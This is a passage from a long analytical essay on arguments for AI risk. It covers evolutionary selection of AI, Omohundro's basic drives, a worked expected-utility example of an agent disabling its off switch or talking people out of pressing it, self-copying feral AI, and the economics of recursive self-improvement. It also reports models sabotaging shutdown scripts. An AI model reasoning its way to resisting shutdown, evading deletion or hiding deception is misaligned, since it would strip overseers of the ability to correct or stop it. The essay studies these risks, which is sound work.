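- "Intractable" describes how the work grows as situations become larger. It gives no figure for any particular size.
- The machine has to acquire its abilities by learning from examples of behaviour.
- The learning method has to succeed on any data of the required form, however strange.

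In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, disputes a proof that creating human-like AI through machine learning would take an infeasible amount of computation. Human behaviour is a highly structured source of data, and the proof does not show that it is among the sources that are hard to learn from. Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to repairing the proof. It would need a precise mathematical definition of "human-like", and it would have to account for how real learning methods favour some patterns over others, which may suit them to the data people produce.

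His objection seems decisive against the broad conclusion. The proof uses no facts about human beings, so if we replace "situation" with "photograph" and "behaviour" with "label", the same steps would prove that learning to label photographs is intractable. Neural networks have done this well for more than a decade. The theorem can be correct about the worst possible data without showing that learning from the data we have is intractable. Similarly, no known method quickly finds the shortest route through every possible set of towns, but delivery companies plan good routes every day.

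No AI result could refute the theorem, because a finite number of successes can't contradict a statement about how difficulty grows without limit. But recent results do weaken van Rooij and colleagues' practical conclusion that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that only looks like human cognition. Even if they are right, the first link in the chain requires a machine that can do AI research, which it could do in a way that no human would. Such a machine could also learn partly by trial and error, keeping the programs that pass a test. The theorem doesn't cover that, because it is about learning from examples of human behaviour.

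## What can evolutionary biology say about the motives of machines?

When a machine learns by trial and error, keeping the programs that pass a test and building on them, it goes through something like evolution. Evolution gave animals their motives as well as their abilities, so people on both sides of the debate about AI risk appeal to it. Some say machines won't want to dominate us because they did not evolve, while others say machines are already evolving or soon will be. The dispute bears on the third link in the chain, the claim that AI systems will pursue aims that conflict with ours.

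### Intelligence without a drive to dominate

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our ancestors. Among primates, a clever individual could rise in rank and leave more offspring. But in their view, intelligence is only a means of reaching goals, and it no more creates a wish to dominate than horns do. Because AI did not go through natural selection, they argue, it had no need for a survival instinct, and they expect it to serve whatever goals people set.

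Part of their evidence comes from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear ranks, while males often fight because only the strongest get to mate. An animal can therefore be intelligent without seeking dominance. But the elephants don't show that an intelligent animal can lack a drive for self-preservation, since females flee from danger too. A machine with that drive could resist shutdown even if it didn't want to rule anyone.

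The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar argument in his book *Enlightenment Now*, part of which appeared in Popular Science as *We're told to fear robots*. In his view, being intelligent is different from wanting something, and human intelligence comes with competitive motives only because it evolved by natural selection, which is a competition. This is almost the same premise as Bostrom's claim that any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal, though Bostrom uses it to warn about AI. If intelligence doesn't determine goals, nobody can assume that a capable machine will be hostile or that it will be kind. An argument about how human motives evolved also can't rule out instrumental convergence, which would give a machine reasons to protect itself even without any selection.

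Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, told Kruel that the human brain took several billion years to evolve, so an artificial brain would need a very similar history to resemble ours. Without that history, the machine might be clever, but probably not in the ways that people are. He thought AI was less likely than a pot plant to take over the world.

Language models have weakened this argument. They have no such history, yet they converse in recognisably human ways because they learned from text that evolved creatures wrote. *Instrumental succession* compares this training to Lamarckian inheritance, in which offspring inherit what their parents acquired during life. A model can also learn to imitate the ambition, revenge and fear of death that fill human writing, so AI could pick up something like our motives second-hand. Whether an imitated motive can become as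 stable as a real one is a question for machine learning rather than evolutionary biology.

Bentley also expected intelligent machines to be very friendly, because people are such dangerous killers that only a stupid machine would get in our way. This argument holds only if machines care about their own survival, and Zador and LeCun say machines have no reason to. It would also fail once people were less of a threat to them.

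### Competition as selection

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued the opposite in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He relies on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Natural selection occurs when:

- individuals differ (variation);
- offspring resemble their parents in these differences (inheritance);
- some variants leave more offspring than others (differences in reproduction).

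Natural selection does not require DNA or living things. Hendrycks expects companies and governments to hand more and more decisions to whichever AI agents work best, to beat their rivals. He thinks the agents that spread this way will tend to deceive people, seek power and have weak moral constraints.

A small but lasting advantage can make one agent far more common than another. If users copy one agent 10% more often than its rival in every round, it will outnumber the rival by more than 100 to 1 after 50 rounds. The result is the same whether users prefer it because it is helpful or because it flatters them.

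A machine can be "selfish" in this argument without wanting anything. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks and colleagues, applies the word to traits that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. An AI that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable systems would count, because people would lose some control. A cigarette is selfish by a similar standard, since it sells by being addictive and harms its buyers. Hendrycks could therefore be right that competition favours harmful AI even if Zador and LeCun are right that AI has no drive to dominate.

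### Does AI meet the three conditions?

The answer depends on what we treat as the individual. In the table, "weights" are the numbers that store what a network has learned, and an open-weight model is one that anyone can download and change.

| What might evolve | Variation | Inheritance | Differences in reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights during one training run | Random at the start, with no fresh supply | Each step builds on the last | Useful patterns grow stronger, but whole networks leave no offspring |
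| Successive commercial models | Designers introduce it on purpose | Code, data and methods, including rivals' ideas | Companies and customers choose |
| Open-weight models | Anyone can make a new version | Near-perfect copies of the weights | Many users choose, with different aims |
| Programs that copy themselves | Needs copying errors or self-modification | Copied weights and instructions | Depends on finding computers and avoiding deletion |

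Training a single network looks least like evolution. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) suggests viewing it as selection among the network's random starting weights, but adds that the process generates no new variation on what survives. A training run therefore lacks the repeated cycle of variation and selection that gave animals their instincts.

Commercial AI models fit the comparison with evolution better, since companies build each one on earlier ones and drop those that do badly. But companies also borrow from rivals and redesign whole systems at once, whereas animals inherit from one or two parents and mostly change in small steps. Only programs that copy themselves and pass on their differences to later copies would evolve much as wild animals do.

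### Breeding and wild selection

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich grant that AI development may meet all three conditions but deny that this makes selfish machines likely. Dog breeding meets them too, since dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. A species usually counts as domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI meets this test because people decide which models to develop and release.

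Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks switches between two meanings of "natural selection". He uses a broad meaning, which includes breeding, to show that AI evolves, but then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses the winners. Hendrycks says in an appendix that the distinction has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree, but reply that it is crucial for predicting whether AIs will be selfish.

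Boudry and Friederich are right, and their criticism refutes the claim that selection by itself will make AI selfish. But it doesn't show what people will select for. They acknowledge that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", because an army could breed AI for killing just as people have bred dogs for fighting.

Market competition could also produce AI that nobody intended. Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation and nuclear power are competitive industries that became safer, thanks to regulation and, in aviation, to customers who care about safety. But airline passengers have a special reason to care, because they are on the plane. When an AI system harms people other than its customers, those customers have less reason to choose a safer one.

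### Evolvable AI

In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about "evolvable AI", systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. They too distinguish breeding from an "ecosystem" in which AI systems reproduce without human control, but they think breeding is less safe than it sounds. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, animal breeders selected traits that did not affect their control over the animals, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which could help a system deceive them or escape.

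Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control. The example is weak because skill at chess does not help a program escape control, as skill at writing code could. His distinction between ability and motive is stronger. He says a desire for self-preservation must come from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. But this leaves out learning from examples and rewards, which is how developers shape most of a model's behaviour. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not go through blind selection, so harmful behaviour, at least, does not require it.

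Müller and colleagues also object that the comparison with domestication assumes central control. Hobbyists and criminals can modify an open-weight model, and they may favour versions that hold people's attention or evade filters. Boudry answers that selection by many breeders with different aims still isn't blind, and that thousands of farmers produced medieval crops without a common plan. Boudry's answer settles how to classify the process but leaves open how dangerous it is.

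Müller and colleagues also disagree with Boudry about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. It picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result. Because the agents write code, a change that makes them better at coding can also make them better at improving themselves. Müller and colleagues see the system as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry points out that people chose the tests, which are bug fixes and programming exercises, so people still decide which agents reproduce.

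He contrasts it with Tierra, an older experiment in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Tierra produced parasites, and then parasites of the parasites, without anyone selecting for them. This result is good evidence that blind selection can produce exploitation in software, though Tierra ran in a closed environment.

A self-improving AI might one day choose its own tests. Boudry and Friederich argue that even this would not be blind selection, because the AI would plan its own evolution. But its foresight would protect us only if it planned with our interests in mind, and we can't learn from evolutionary theory whether it would.

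### Selecting for good behaviour

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that developers can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour, so they may miss rare catastrophic failures. Simple statistics supports this. If a system passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000 (at 95% confidence), or about 1,000 failures in a million uses.

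Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also worked for millennia without understanding genetics. His paper with Friederich gives the less comforting example of potato breeders, who sometimes produced poisonous potatoes while trying to improve the crop, though these could harm only the people who ate them.

A system that understands how people select AI systems might also pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich object that it would need selfish aims before it had any reason to pretend, so the argument assumes what it is supposed to explain. This objection succeeds against Hendrycks's argument if selection has to produce those aims. If training produces them in some other way, selection could favour systems that hide them. Boudry is reassured that companies retrain models that behave deceptively, but companies can retrain only the models they catch, so they may end up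 favouring deception that is harder to detect.

### What if AI went feral?

Animals go feral when they escape human control and breed on their own, and both camps think AI systems that did the same would be dangerous. Müller and colleagues cite recent experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt, or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They accept that this copying is not yet a result of evolution. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses also copy themselves but do not vary, so they do not evolve.

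If the copies did vary, imperfect attempts to delete them would favour those hardest to delete, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose 1,000 of a million copies are evasive, and each purge deletes 99% of ordinary copies but only half of the evasive ones. The evasive share would rise from 0.1% to about 5% after one purge and 71% after two. Only about 350 copies would then remain, so the outcome would depend on whether they multiply faster than people can repeat the purge.

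Boudry expects a long arms race, like the one between viruses and antivirus software, and observes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. A parasite that needs its host can do only so much harm and still spread. But one fungus has driven dozens of amphibian species to extinction, partly because it can survive on hardier species. A self-copying program needs computers and electricity, and it needs people only until robots can maintain both without them.

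One of Boudry's readers made the more encouraging point that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they descend from animals that people bred. Feral AI would also start with whatever traits its developers had trained into it. How long those traits lasted would depend on how fast the AI reproduced and whether docile copies spread less well than others.

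### Could humans and AI evolve together?

Evolution also produces partnerships. Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, consider whether people and AI could become so dependent on each other that they form a single unit of evolution. Something similar happened when complex cells evolved. Free-living bacteria became mitochondria, which now reproduce along with the cell.

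Paul Rainey's later work from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, sets out conditions for recognising such a change. Combinations of humans and AI would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation as units. People now use AI constantly, but children don't inherit a particular system from their parents as a cell inherits mitochondria. If they ever did, humans and AI would share an interest in reproduction, though not necessarily as equals. Mitochondria have lost most of their genes and can't live alone, and the theory doesn't predict which partner would end up like them.

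### What biologists know and what they must borrow

The biologists and philosophers in this dispute hardly disagree about biology. An evolutionary biologist can say with authority that selection works in software, that its results depend on who controls reproduction, and that leaky control favours escape. To apply this to AI, the biologist has to borrow several facts from people who build and test it:

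- whether systems can obtain computing power and copy themselves outside their developers' control;
- whether the copies differ in ways that later copies keep;
- whether training for greater ability also makes a system harder to correct;
- how often developers fail to notice deception.

Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators need measurable thresholds for deciding when a system has become evolvable enough to need controls. Biologists can help decide what to measure, but computer scientists will have to take most of the measurements.

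Müller and colleagues also appeal to expertise. They find it alarming that their "intuition" agrees with that of Hendrycks, an expert on AI safety, and they mention that their team includes Szathmáry, a creator of the theory of major evolutionary transitions. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they had read Hendrycks's paper and rely on one of its arguments. Szathmáry's theory explains past transitions. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts seven or eight of these in nearly four billion years, so nobody could have had practice at predicting the next one.

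Boudry, a philosopher, wants biologists and psychologists to have more say about what it means for a machine to have goals. The two biologists he is arguing with are more worried about the risk from AI than he is.

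## Does decision theory tell us how a self-improving AI would behave?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. It gives a precise answer to Boudry's question of what it means for a machine to have goals, by defining a goal as a consistent ranking of possible outcomes. Early writers on AI risk relied on this theory because they had no advanced AI to observe. Economists use it to predict how people will respond to a price rise without knowing how their brains work, and it seemed that the same method could predict how machines that nobody had built would behave. Hayes, by contrast, saw no practical use for formal models of intelligence.

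### Omohundro's basic AI drives

At a conference in Memphis in March 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro asked his audience to imagine a robot that only wants to play chess. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he argues that unless its designers are very careful, the robot will resist attempts to turn it off, break into other computers to copy itself, and steal resources. His paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) calls such tendencies "drives", meaning that a system will have them unless somebody deliberately counteracts them. The argument runs as follows:

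1. A capable system takes the actions that it expects to serve its goal best, whether it is a neural network or some other kind of program.
2. Better software helps with every later task, so the system will want to improve itself.
3. Inconsistent preferences waste resources. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself will remove them, until it behaves as if it maximises expected utility.
4. It will protect its goal, because a future version with a different goal would work for something else.
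5. It will protect itself and gather resources, because a robot that is off plays no chess and a robot with more resources can play more of it.

Omohundro thought that designers could not simply forbid self-improvement. If they gave a system an aversion to changing its own code, it might build another program to do the work instead.

### Four conditions and a money pump

The claim about inconsistent preferences leans on a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns choices between lotteries, where a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The theorem has four conditions, which apply to any lotteries X, Y and Z:

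- **Completeness:** the agent prefers X to Y, prefers Y to X, or is exactly indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse than Y.

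An agent meets all four conditions exactly when we can give every outcome x a number u(x) such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility,

p₁ × u(x₁) + p₂ × u(x₂) + …

The theorem does not show whether any real agent meets its conditions. Omohundro argued that capable agents will meet them, using what economists call a money pump. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and will pay $1 for each move to a city it prefers. Starting in Chicago, it pays to go to New York, then to Memphis, then back to Chicago. It has lost $3 to end up where it started, and it would pay to make the same trip again.

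Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, makes a similar case in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. He presents the result as one of a large family of "coherence theorems" that all point to the same core properties. He adds that consistency doesn't tell an agent what to want. For example, any of the six ways to rank three pizza toppings from best to worst avoids the money pump.

### From expected utility to instrumental convergence

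Suppose an agent values a finished task at 10 and shutdown at 0, and there is a 30% chance that someone will shut it down before it finishes. If it accepts that chance, its expected utility is

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

If it can remove the chance at a cost of 1, perhaps by disabling the off switch, its expected utility is

10 − 1 = 9.

An agent that maximises expected utility therefore disables the switch. It would give up as much as 3 units of utility to do so, which is the chance of shutdown multiplied by what it would lose. If disabling the switch used up 4 units, the agent would end up with 6, so it would accept the risk of shutdown instead.

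This agent doesn't need an evolved fear of death to resist shutdown, and the calculation is the same whether its task is proving a theorem or making tea. Similar arithmetic applies to other means. Extra computing power that raised the chance of success from 70% to 90% would be worth up to 2. A new goal would leave the old task unfinished, so the agent would have the same reason to resist being given one as it has to resist shutdown. This is the reasoning behind instrumental convergence. Bostrom lists five convergent means: survival, unchanged goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

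The result changes if the agent also values being correctable. Suppose it gains 4 units of utility for leaving the off switch working, whether or not anyone uses it. Leaving the switch working is then worth 7 + 4 = 11 and disabling it is still worth 9, so the agent leaves it alone. Any bonus above 2 has this effect.

The agent may do even better by talking people out of using the switch. If it can, and this also subtracts 1, it finishes the task and keeps the bonus, for a total of 10 + 4 − 1 = 13. The switch still works, but nobody presses it, so the agent isn't correctable in the way the designers intended.

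Designers could instead give value to shutdown. If shutdown is worth s, accepting the 30% chance of it is worth 7 + 0.3s, which is more than 9 when s is above about 6.7. But if s is above 10, the agent would rather shut down than finish, so it has a reason to provoke people into pressing the switch. The safe range shrinks as the agent gets better at disabling switches. If disabling the switch lowers the agent's payoff by 0.1 instead of 1, s has to be between about 9.7 and 10.

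Nate Soares, Yudkowsky, Stuart Armstrong and another colleague studied this problem for MIRI in 2015. None of the utility functions they examined met all their requirements. One proposal made the agent exactly indifferent to whether anyone pressed the switch, but gave the agent no reason to build the same obedience into other machines it created, which is a serious gap for a self-improving AI.

### Thornley on completeness

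In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the premise on which Omohundro and Yudkowsky's argument rests. He says no theorem establishes that an agent which doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to end up with something worse by its own standards. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't concern exploitation. Some of the other results people cite do concern exploitation or self-defeating choices, but they either constrain only an agent's beliefs or assume that its preferences are complete and transitive.

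Thornley concentrates on completeness. You might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer that option. If the dollar makes no difference, you have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and your preferences are incomplete.

A gap in your preferences allows trades that leave you worse off, but it doesn't force you to make them. You might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone, which would leave you a dollar down. You can avoid this by never choosing an option that you like less than one you have already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, you would refuse the egg alone and keep the album. Thornley proves that an agent can follow this rule without ever acting against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences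 are transitive and it knows in advance which trades it will meet.

In the shutdown example, an agent with a gap between finishing its task and being shut down can't be described by a single pair of numbers like 10 and 0, and it might not give up anything to keep the switch from working. Thornley has since proposed training AI systems to have such gaps as a safety measure.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in the discussion below the essay with a short theorem. If an agent would pay to move from world 1 to world 2 and from world 2 to world 3, and would move from world 3 back to world 1 without being paid, then anyone can keep taking its money by leading it around the circle. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only cyclic preferences. Shah accepted that expected utility also needs completeness, though he thought it unreasonable to expect a summary in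 plain English to list every assumption. They agreed on the mathematics but still disagreed about whether other writers had made a serious mistake.

Thornley is right that completeness needs its own defence. His rule shows that a capable agent could have gaps in its preferences without being worse off for them. Whether training would produce such an agent is a separate question.

### How consistent does an AI have to be?

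The philosopher Adam Bales accepts that money pumps can support completeness but says nobody has built one for continuity. The nearest attempt involves an agent that would pay a penny to avoid even the tiniest chance of some terrible outcome. That preference may be odd, but it doesn't guarantee a loss. Thornley says a book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson contains money pumps for all four conditions, while Bales cites the same book for his claim that continuity lacks one.

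Bales also doubts that success requires consistency. On a company board with three members, one majority can prefer X to Y, another Y to Z, and a third Z to X. The board then has cyclic preferences even though each member's are consistent, yet such companies survive in highly competitive markets. Rivals rarely get the chance to exploit these preferences with a money pump, and a fraudster would find it easier to lie. Consistency also has a drawback, because checking every choice against a detailed picture of the world takes an enormous amount of computation. Bales concludes that development will push AI towards consistency, especially where exploitation is a real danger, but may not make it fully consistent.

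That seems the most reasonable reading of the money-pump argument, but it is less reassuring than it might appear. The shutdown example requires only rough consistency, since the agent only has to notice that 9 is more than 7.

Shah's main objection would apply even to a perfectly consistent agent. He argues that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that twitches forever maximises one that gives 1 to a lifetime of twitching and 0 to everything else. Likewise, the agent that circles between Memphis, New York and Chicago may enjoy the journey. So even if we know that an AI maximises expected utility, we can't conclude that it pursues goals in the ordinary sense, such as getting a task done despite obstacles.

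Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, calls this reasoning technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between consistency and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also defends a connection, but as a pressure on AI systems rather than a proof of how they will behave. A system that already pursues something wastefully would get more of it by becoming more consistent. This is plausible for a system that already has goals, but the twitching robot has none.

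Shah thinks there are plausible reasons to expect goal-directed AI, but that these theorems don't provide them. One obvious reason is that customers pay for systems that carry out long tasks and find a way round obstacles, so companies train AI to do this.

### Gallow's randomly chosen desires

In the worked example, we know what the agent wants, and being shut down would prevent the agent from getting it. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent if we knew nothing about its desires. He argues that Bostrom wrongly infers that an AI would pursue resources from the fact that they would be useful to it. A billion dollars would help most people get what they want, but few people try to become billionaires, because it would take years and they would probably fail. Similarly, an AI that wants only to fetch you a quart of milk as quickly as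 possible has no reason to stop and gather resources.

Gallow, a philosopher, represents our ignorance of what an agent wants by drawing at random the value it places on each possible future. For any two options, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. With more options, or with a series of choices, three biases appear.

| The agent leans towards | Why |
|---|---|
| Options that leave less to chance | An uncertain option averages good and bad futures, so it is less often the very best |
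| Options that keep later choices open | It can pick the best of what comes later |
| Keeping its present desires | Its future self will then choose what it now wants |

The bias towards keeping choices open can be large. Suppose an agent sees one of ten prizes each day and the game ends when it takes one. If the prizes' values all come from the same distribution, the first prize is the best only one time in ten, so the agent passes it up 90% of the time. The bias towards keeping desires is smaller in Gallow's simplest case. An agent that keeps its desires can later choose a or b, while one that changes them will certainly choose a. Two of the three possible futures require the agent to keep its desires, so if the futures' values all come from the same distribution, it keeps them two-thirds of the time.

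Neither bias amounts to a drive for survival. An agent leans towards playing Russian roulette, which gives it another choice if it survives, over taking a safe option that ends the game. When readers pressed Gallow about plans to seek power, he answered that one bias favours such plans because there are more of them, while the other counts against them because they leave more to chance. He had no idea which bias would be stronger.

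Gallow concludes that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. His conclusion is a good answer to anyone who argues from total ignorance about an AI's desires. But companies don't pick desires at random, and an agent trained to finish tasks could be much closer to the worked example than to an agent with randomly chosen desires. Gallow grants this and says we have to judge the danger by studying what AI systems actually want, if anything.

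Other philosophers question even the drive to keep one's goals, which Gallow considers the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that an agent that drops a goal never fails to pursue a goal it has, because it no longer has the goal when it stops pursuing it. Nate Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that the instrumental convergence thesis needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that two existing accounts don't support the dangerous version.

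An agent might also change its goals on purpose. Omohundro allowed that an agent might add a taste for revenge to its utility function and let others see the change, so that they believe its threats. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) go further and suggest that intelligence could shape an AI's goals, because AIs in fierce competition might converge on nearly the same utility function, one suited to bargaining and threats.

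### Would an AI fear its own successors?

Self-improvement is on both Omohundro's list and Bostrom's, but the law professor Peter Salib uses their own premises to argue against including it in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He accepts that goals and intelligence can vary independently, that capable systems tend to seek power, and that it is hard to make them share their makers' goals. He argues that if these are reasons for people to fear a more capable AI, they are equally good reasons for an AI to fear one. By "fear" he means only that the AI would act as if it were afraid.

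His example is an AI that makes paper clips and builds a stronger AI to collect steel. The stronger AI then starts to take apart the hardware the first one runs on. Copying the first AI's goal into its successor may not help. If the goal is to maximise the paper clips that *I* make, the successor will try to maximise its own output, which makes it a rival. Training the successor on the same rewards may not help either, because systems often learn to pursue something that merely coincided with the reward. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a world with plenty of keys, it went on collecting keys it had no use for.

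The worked example can include this risk. Suppose an AI expects 7 if it stays as it is, 9 if it builds a better successor that shares its goal, and 0 if the successor has a different goal. If the probability of a different goal is q, building the successor has an expected value of 9 × (1 − q), which is more than 7 only if q is below about 22%.

Salib argues that the outcome depends on the order in which AI gains three abilities: recognising this risk, improving itself, and making a successor share its goals. He thinks they will probably arrive in that order, because most people can understand the risk, few can advance AI, and nobody has worked out how to make an AI share their goals. He therefore predicts that AI progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if the AIs have any influence over it.

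MIRI found a more abstract obstacle in 2013, when Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied an agent that acts only when it can prove the action is good. To approve a successor that reasons by the same rules, the agent would have to prove that everything those rules prove is true. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows that no consistent set of rules strong enough for arithmetic can prove this about itself. In the simplest version, the agent could approve only successors with weaker rules, so the rules would weaken with each generation. Real systems don't wait for proofs before they act, so the result doesn't predict that they will stop improving themselves.

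Salib is right that the listed drives can conflict, but he compares building a successor with having none. Companies replace their models every few months, so an AI that refused to help would get a successor anyway, and it might prefer one it had shaped. Salib considers whether AIs would sabotage human research to keep successors from being built. He counts such sabotage as protection against superintelligence, but it would also mean that people had lost control of their own laboratories.

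AI systems already help to develop their successors because people tell them to, so recursive self-improvement can go ahead without an AI that wants it. This doesn't refute Salib, who sets aside tools that people use to improve AI, while calling them a serious danger.

### Does a good argument need an expert?

Armstrong, who had studied the poor record of AI forecasts, commented that claims like Omohundro's are far more solid than predictions of dates, partly because they depend much more on arguments than on expertise. As a comparison, he said that people failed to predict when the iPhone would arrive, but once it did, it was subject to the usual economic laws of copying and competition.

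He is right that an argument's validity doesn't depend on who makes it, so it doesn't matter that Yudkowsky has no university degree. But a reader can follow every step of an argument and still not notice a missing condition. Thornley says that the mistake about completeness stood for more than a decade, although people only had to look up what the theorems state. Specialists had known about the issue for much longer. Omohundro's talk credits the economist Robert Aumann with extending the theory in the early 1960s, and Aumann published a paper in 1962 on how to do without completeness.

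The iPhone comparison also makes Omohundro's argument look better supported than it was, because economists had seen how competition affected thousands of earlier products, while nobody in 2008 had seen a capable machine develop any of the drives he described.

Specialists disagree about what an ideally rational agent would do, so credentials don't settle everything. In one of Gallow's puzzles, a perfect predictor has already given an agent 100 paper clips if it foresaw that the agent would later hand over 1. Before the agent decides whether to do so, the predictor will reveal its prediction, unless the agent pays 90 clips to remain ignorant. Some theorists say that the agent should refuse to pay the 90, hand over the 1 as planned, and end up with 99. Others say that the agent can't trust itself to hand over the 1 once it knows the prediction, so it should pay to remain ignorant and end up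 with 9. Even an ideal agent's behaviour is therefore hard to predict without first taking a side in this disagreement.

### From ideal agents to trained systems

Mathematicians can vouch for only some of the steps from the theorem to a dangerous machine.

| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| Preferences that meet the four conditions amount to maximising expected utility | Proved |
| An agent that pays for every move around a cycle can lose money without limit | Proved |
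| An agent with the utilities in the worked example disables the switch | Follows by arithmetic |
| Capable AI will come to meet the four conditions | Disputed |
| Trained systems rank outcomes consistently and put shutdown near the bottom | A question of fact about each system |

Only the last claim connects the theory to real machines. Developers don't write a utility function into a language model, and nobody can yet determine its goals from its weights.

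Some behaviour looks like what Omohundro predicted. In 2025 Palisade Research reported that several language models, while working on maths problems, had sabotaged a script that was about to shut them down. A model could do this because it weighs outcomes as the agent in the example does, or because training rewarded it for getting past whatever blocked a task. More training might break a habit learned that way, but an agent that ranked shutdown as the worst outcome would look for another way to avoid it.

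The worked example suggests how to tell the two apart. If the chance of shutdown rises from 30% to 50%, the agent should sacrifice up to 5 instead of 3 to avoid it, and if the task is worth half as much, it should sacrifice half as much. It would be strong evidence for the premise if a model followed this pattern across many kinds of task, and evidence against it if the model's choices changed with the wording of the prompt. A decision theorist could design this test, but machine-learning researchers would have to run it and repeat it for every new model.

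## Can economists or laboratory staff tell whether AI research would speed itself up?

The second step in the argument is the claim that each round of AI-assisted research speeds up the next by enough to make progress accelerate. Economists have modelled how research effort turns into results for decades, but AI companies publish little of the data needed for these models. Company staff can see the data, but they have a stake in the answer.

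### The feedback model

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that A doubles when researchers find a way to reach the same ability with half the computing power. Let R be research effort. In a standard model of innovation, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, the growth rate of A is proportional to

R^λ × A^(−β).

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.5, progress slows by about 29% each time A doubles, unless research effort grows.

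If AI does all the research, so that R rises in proportion to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β), which rises with A only if λ is greater than β. The table shows what happens when β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes six months.

| λ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 93% | 3.2 months |
| 0.5 | 100% | 6 months |
| 0.4 | 107% | 11.2 months |

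Good assumed that λ exceeds β when he wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. If λ is 0.6, the shrinking doubling times add up to only about seven and a half years, after which A would be infinite. Nothing real can be infinite, so λ or β would have to change before then, and we can't work out from the model when.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this runaway case. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for a weaker condition, in which progress can speed up without any growth in human staff, computing power or other outside inputs. This condition could hold for a while and then stop. The lead author, Tom Cunningham, works at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and most of his eight co-authors are at universities. In a research note (METR, 2026), two of them say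 they want to know whether to expect AI capabilities to grow faster than over the past five years.

AI companies have roughly tripled their staff and chips each year, which alone could produce fast, steady progress even if AI weren't speeding up its own research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes this feedback with a "reproduction number", like the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. Above 1, small improvements compound from one generation of AI to the next. A laboratory could pass 1 before anybody noticed an acceleration, and it could also progress rapidly while staying below 1. Laboratory staff therefore can't tell from the speed of progress alone whether the number is above 1.

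### Is the feedback strong enough now?

Economists can estimate the ratio λ/β without knowing either exponent. If progress is steady, R^λ must grow as fast as A^β, where R is research effort and A is efficiency, so λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency and research effort both triple every year, the ratio is 1.

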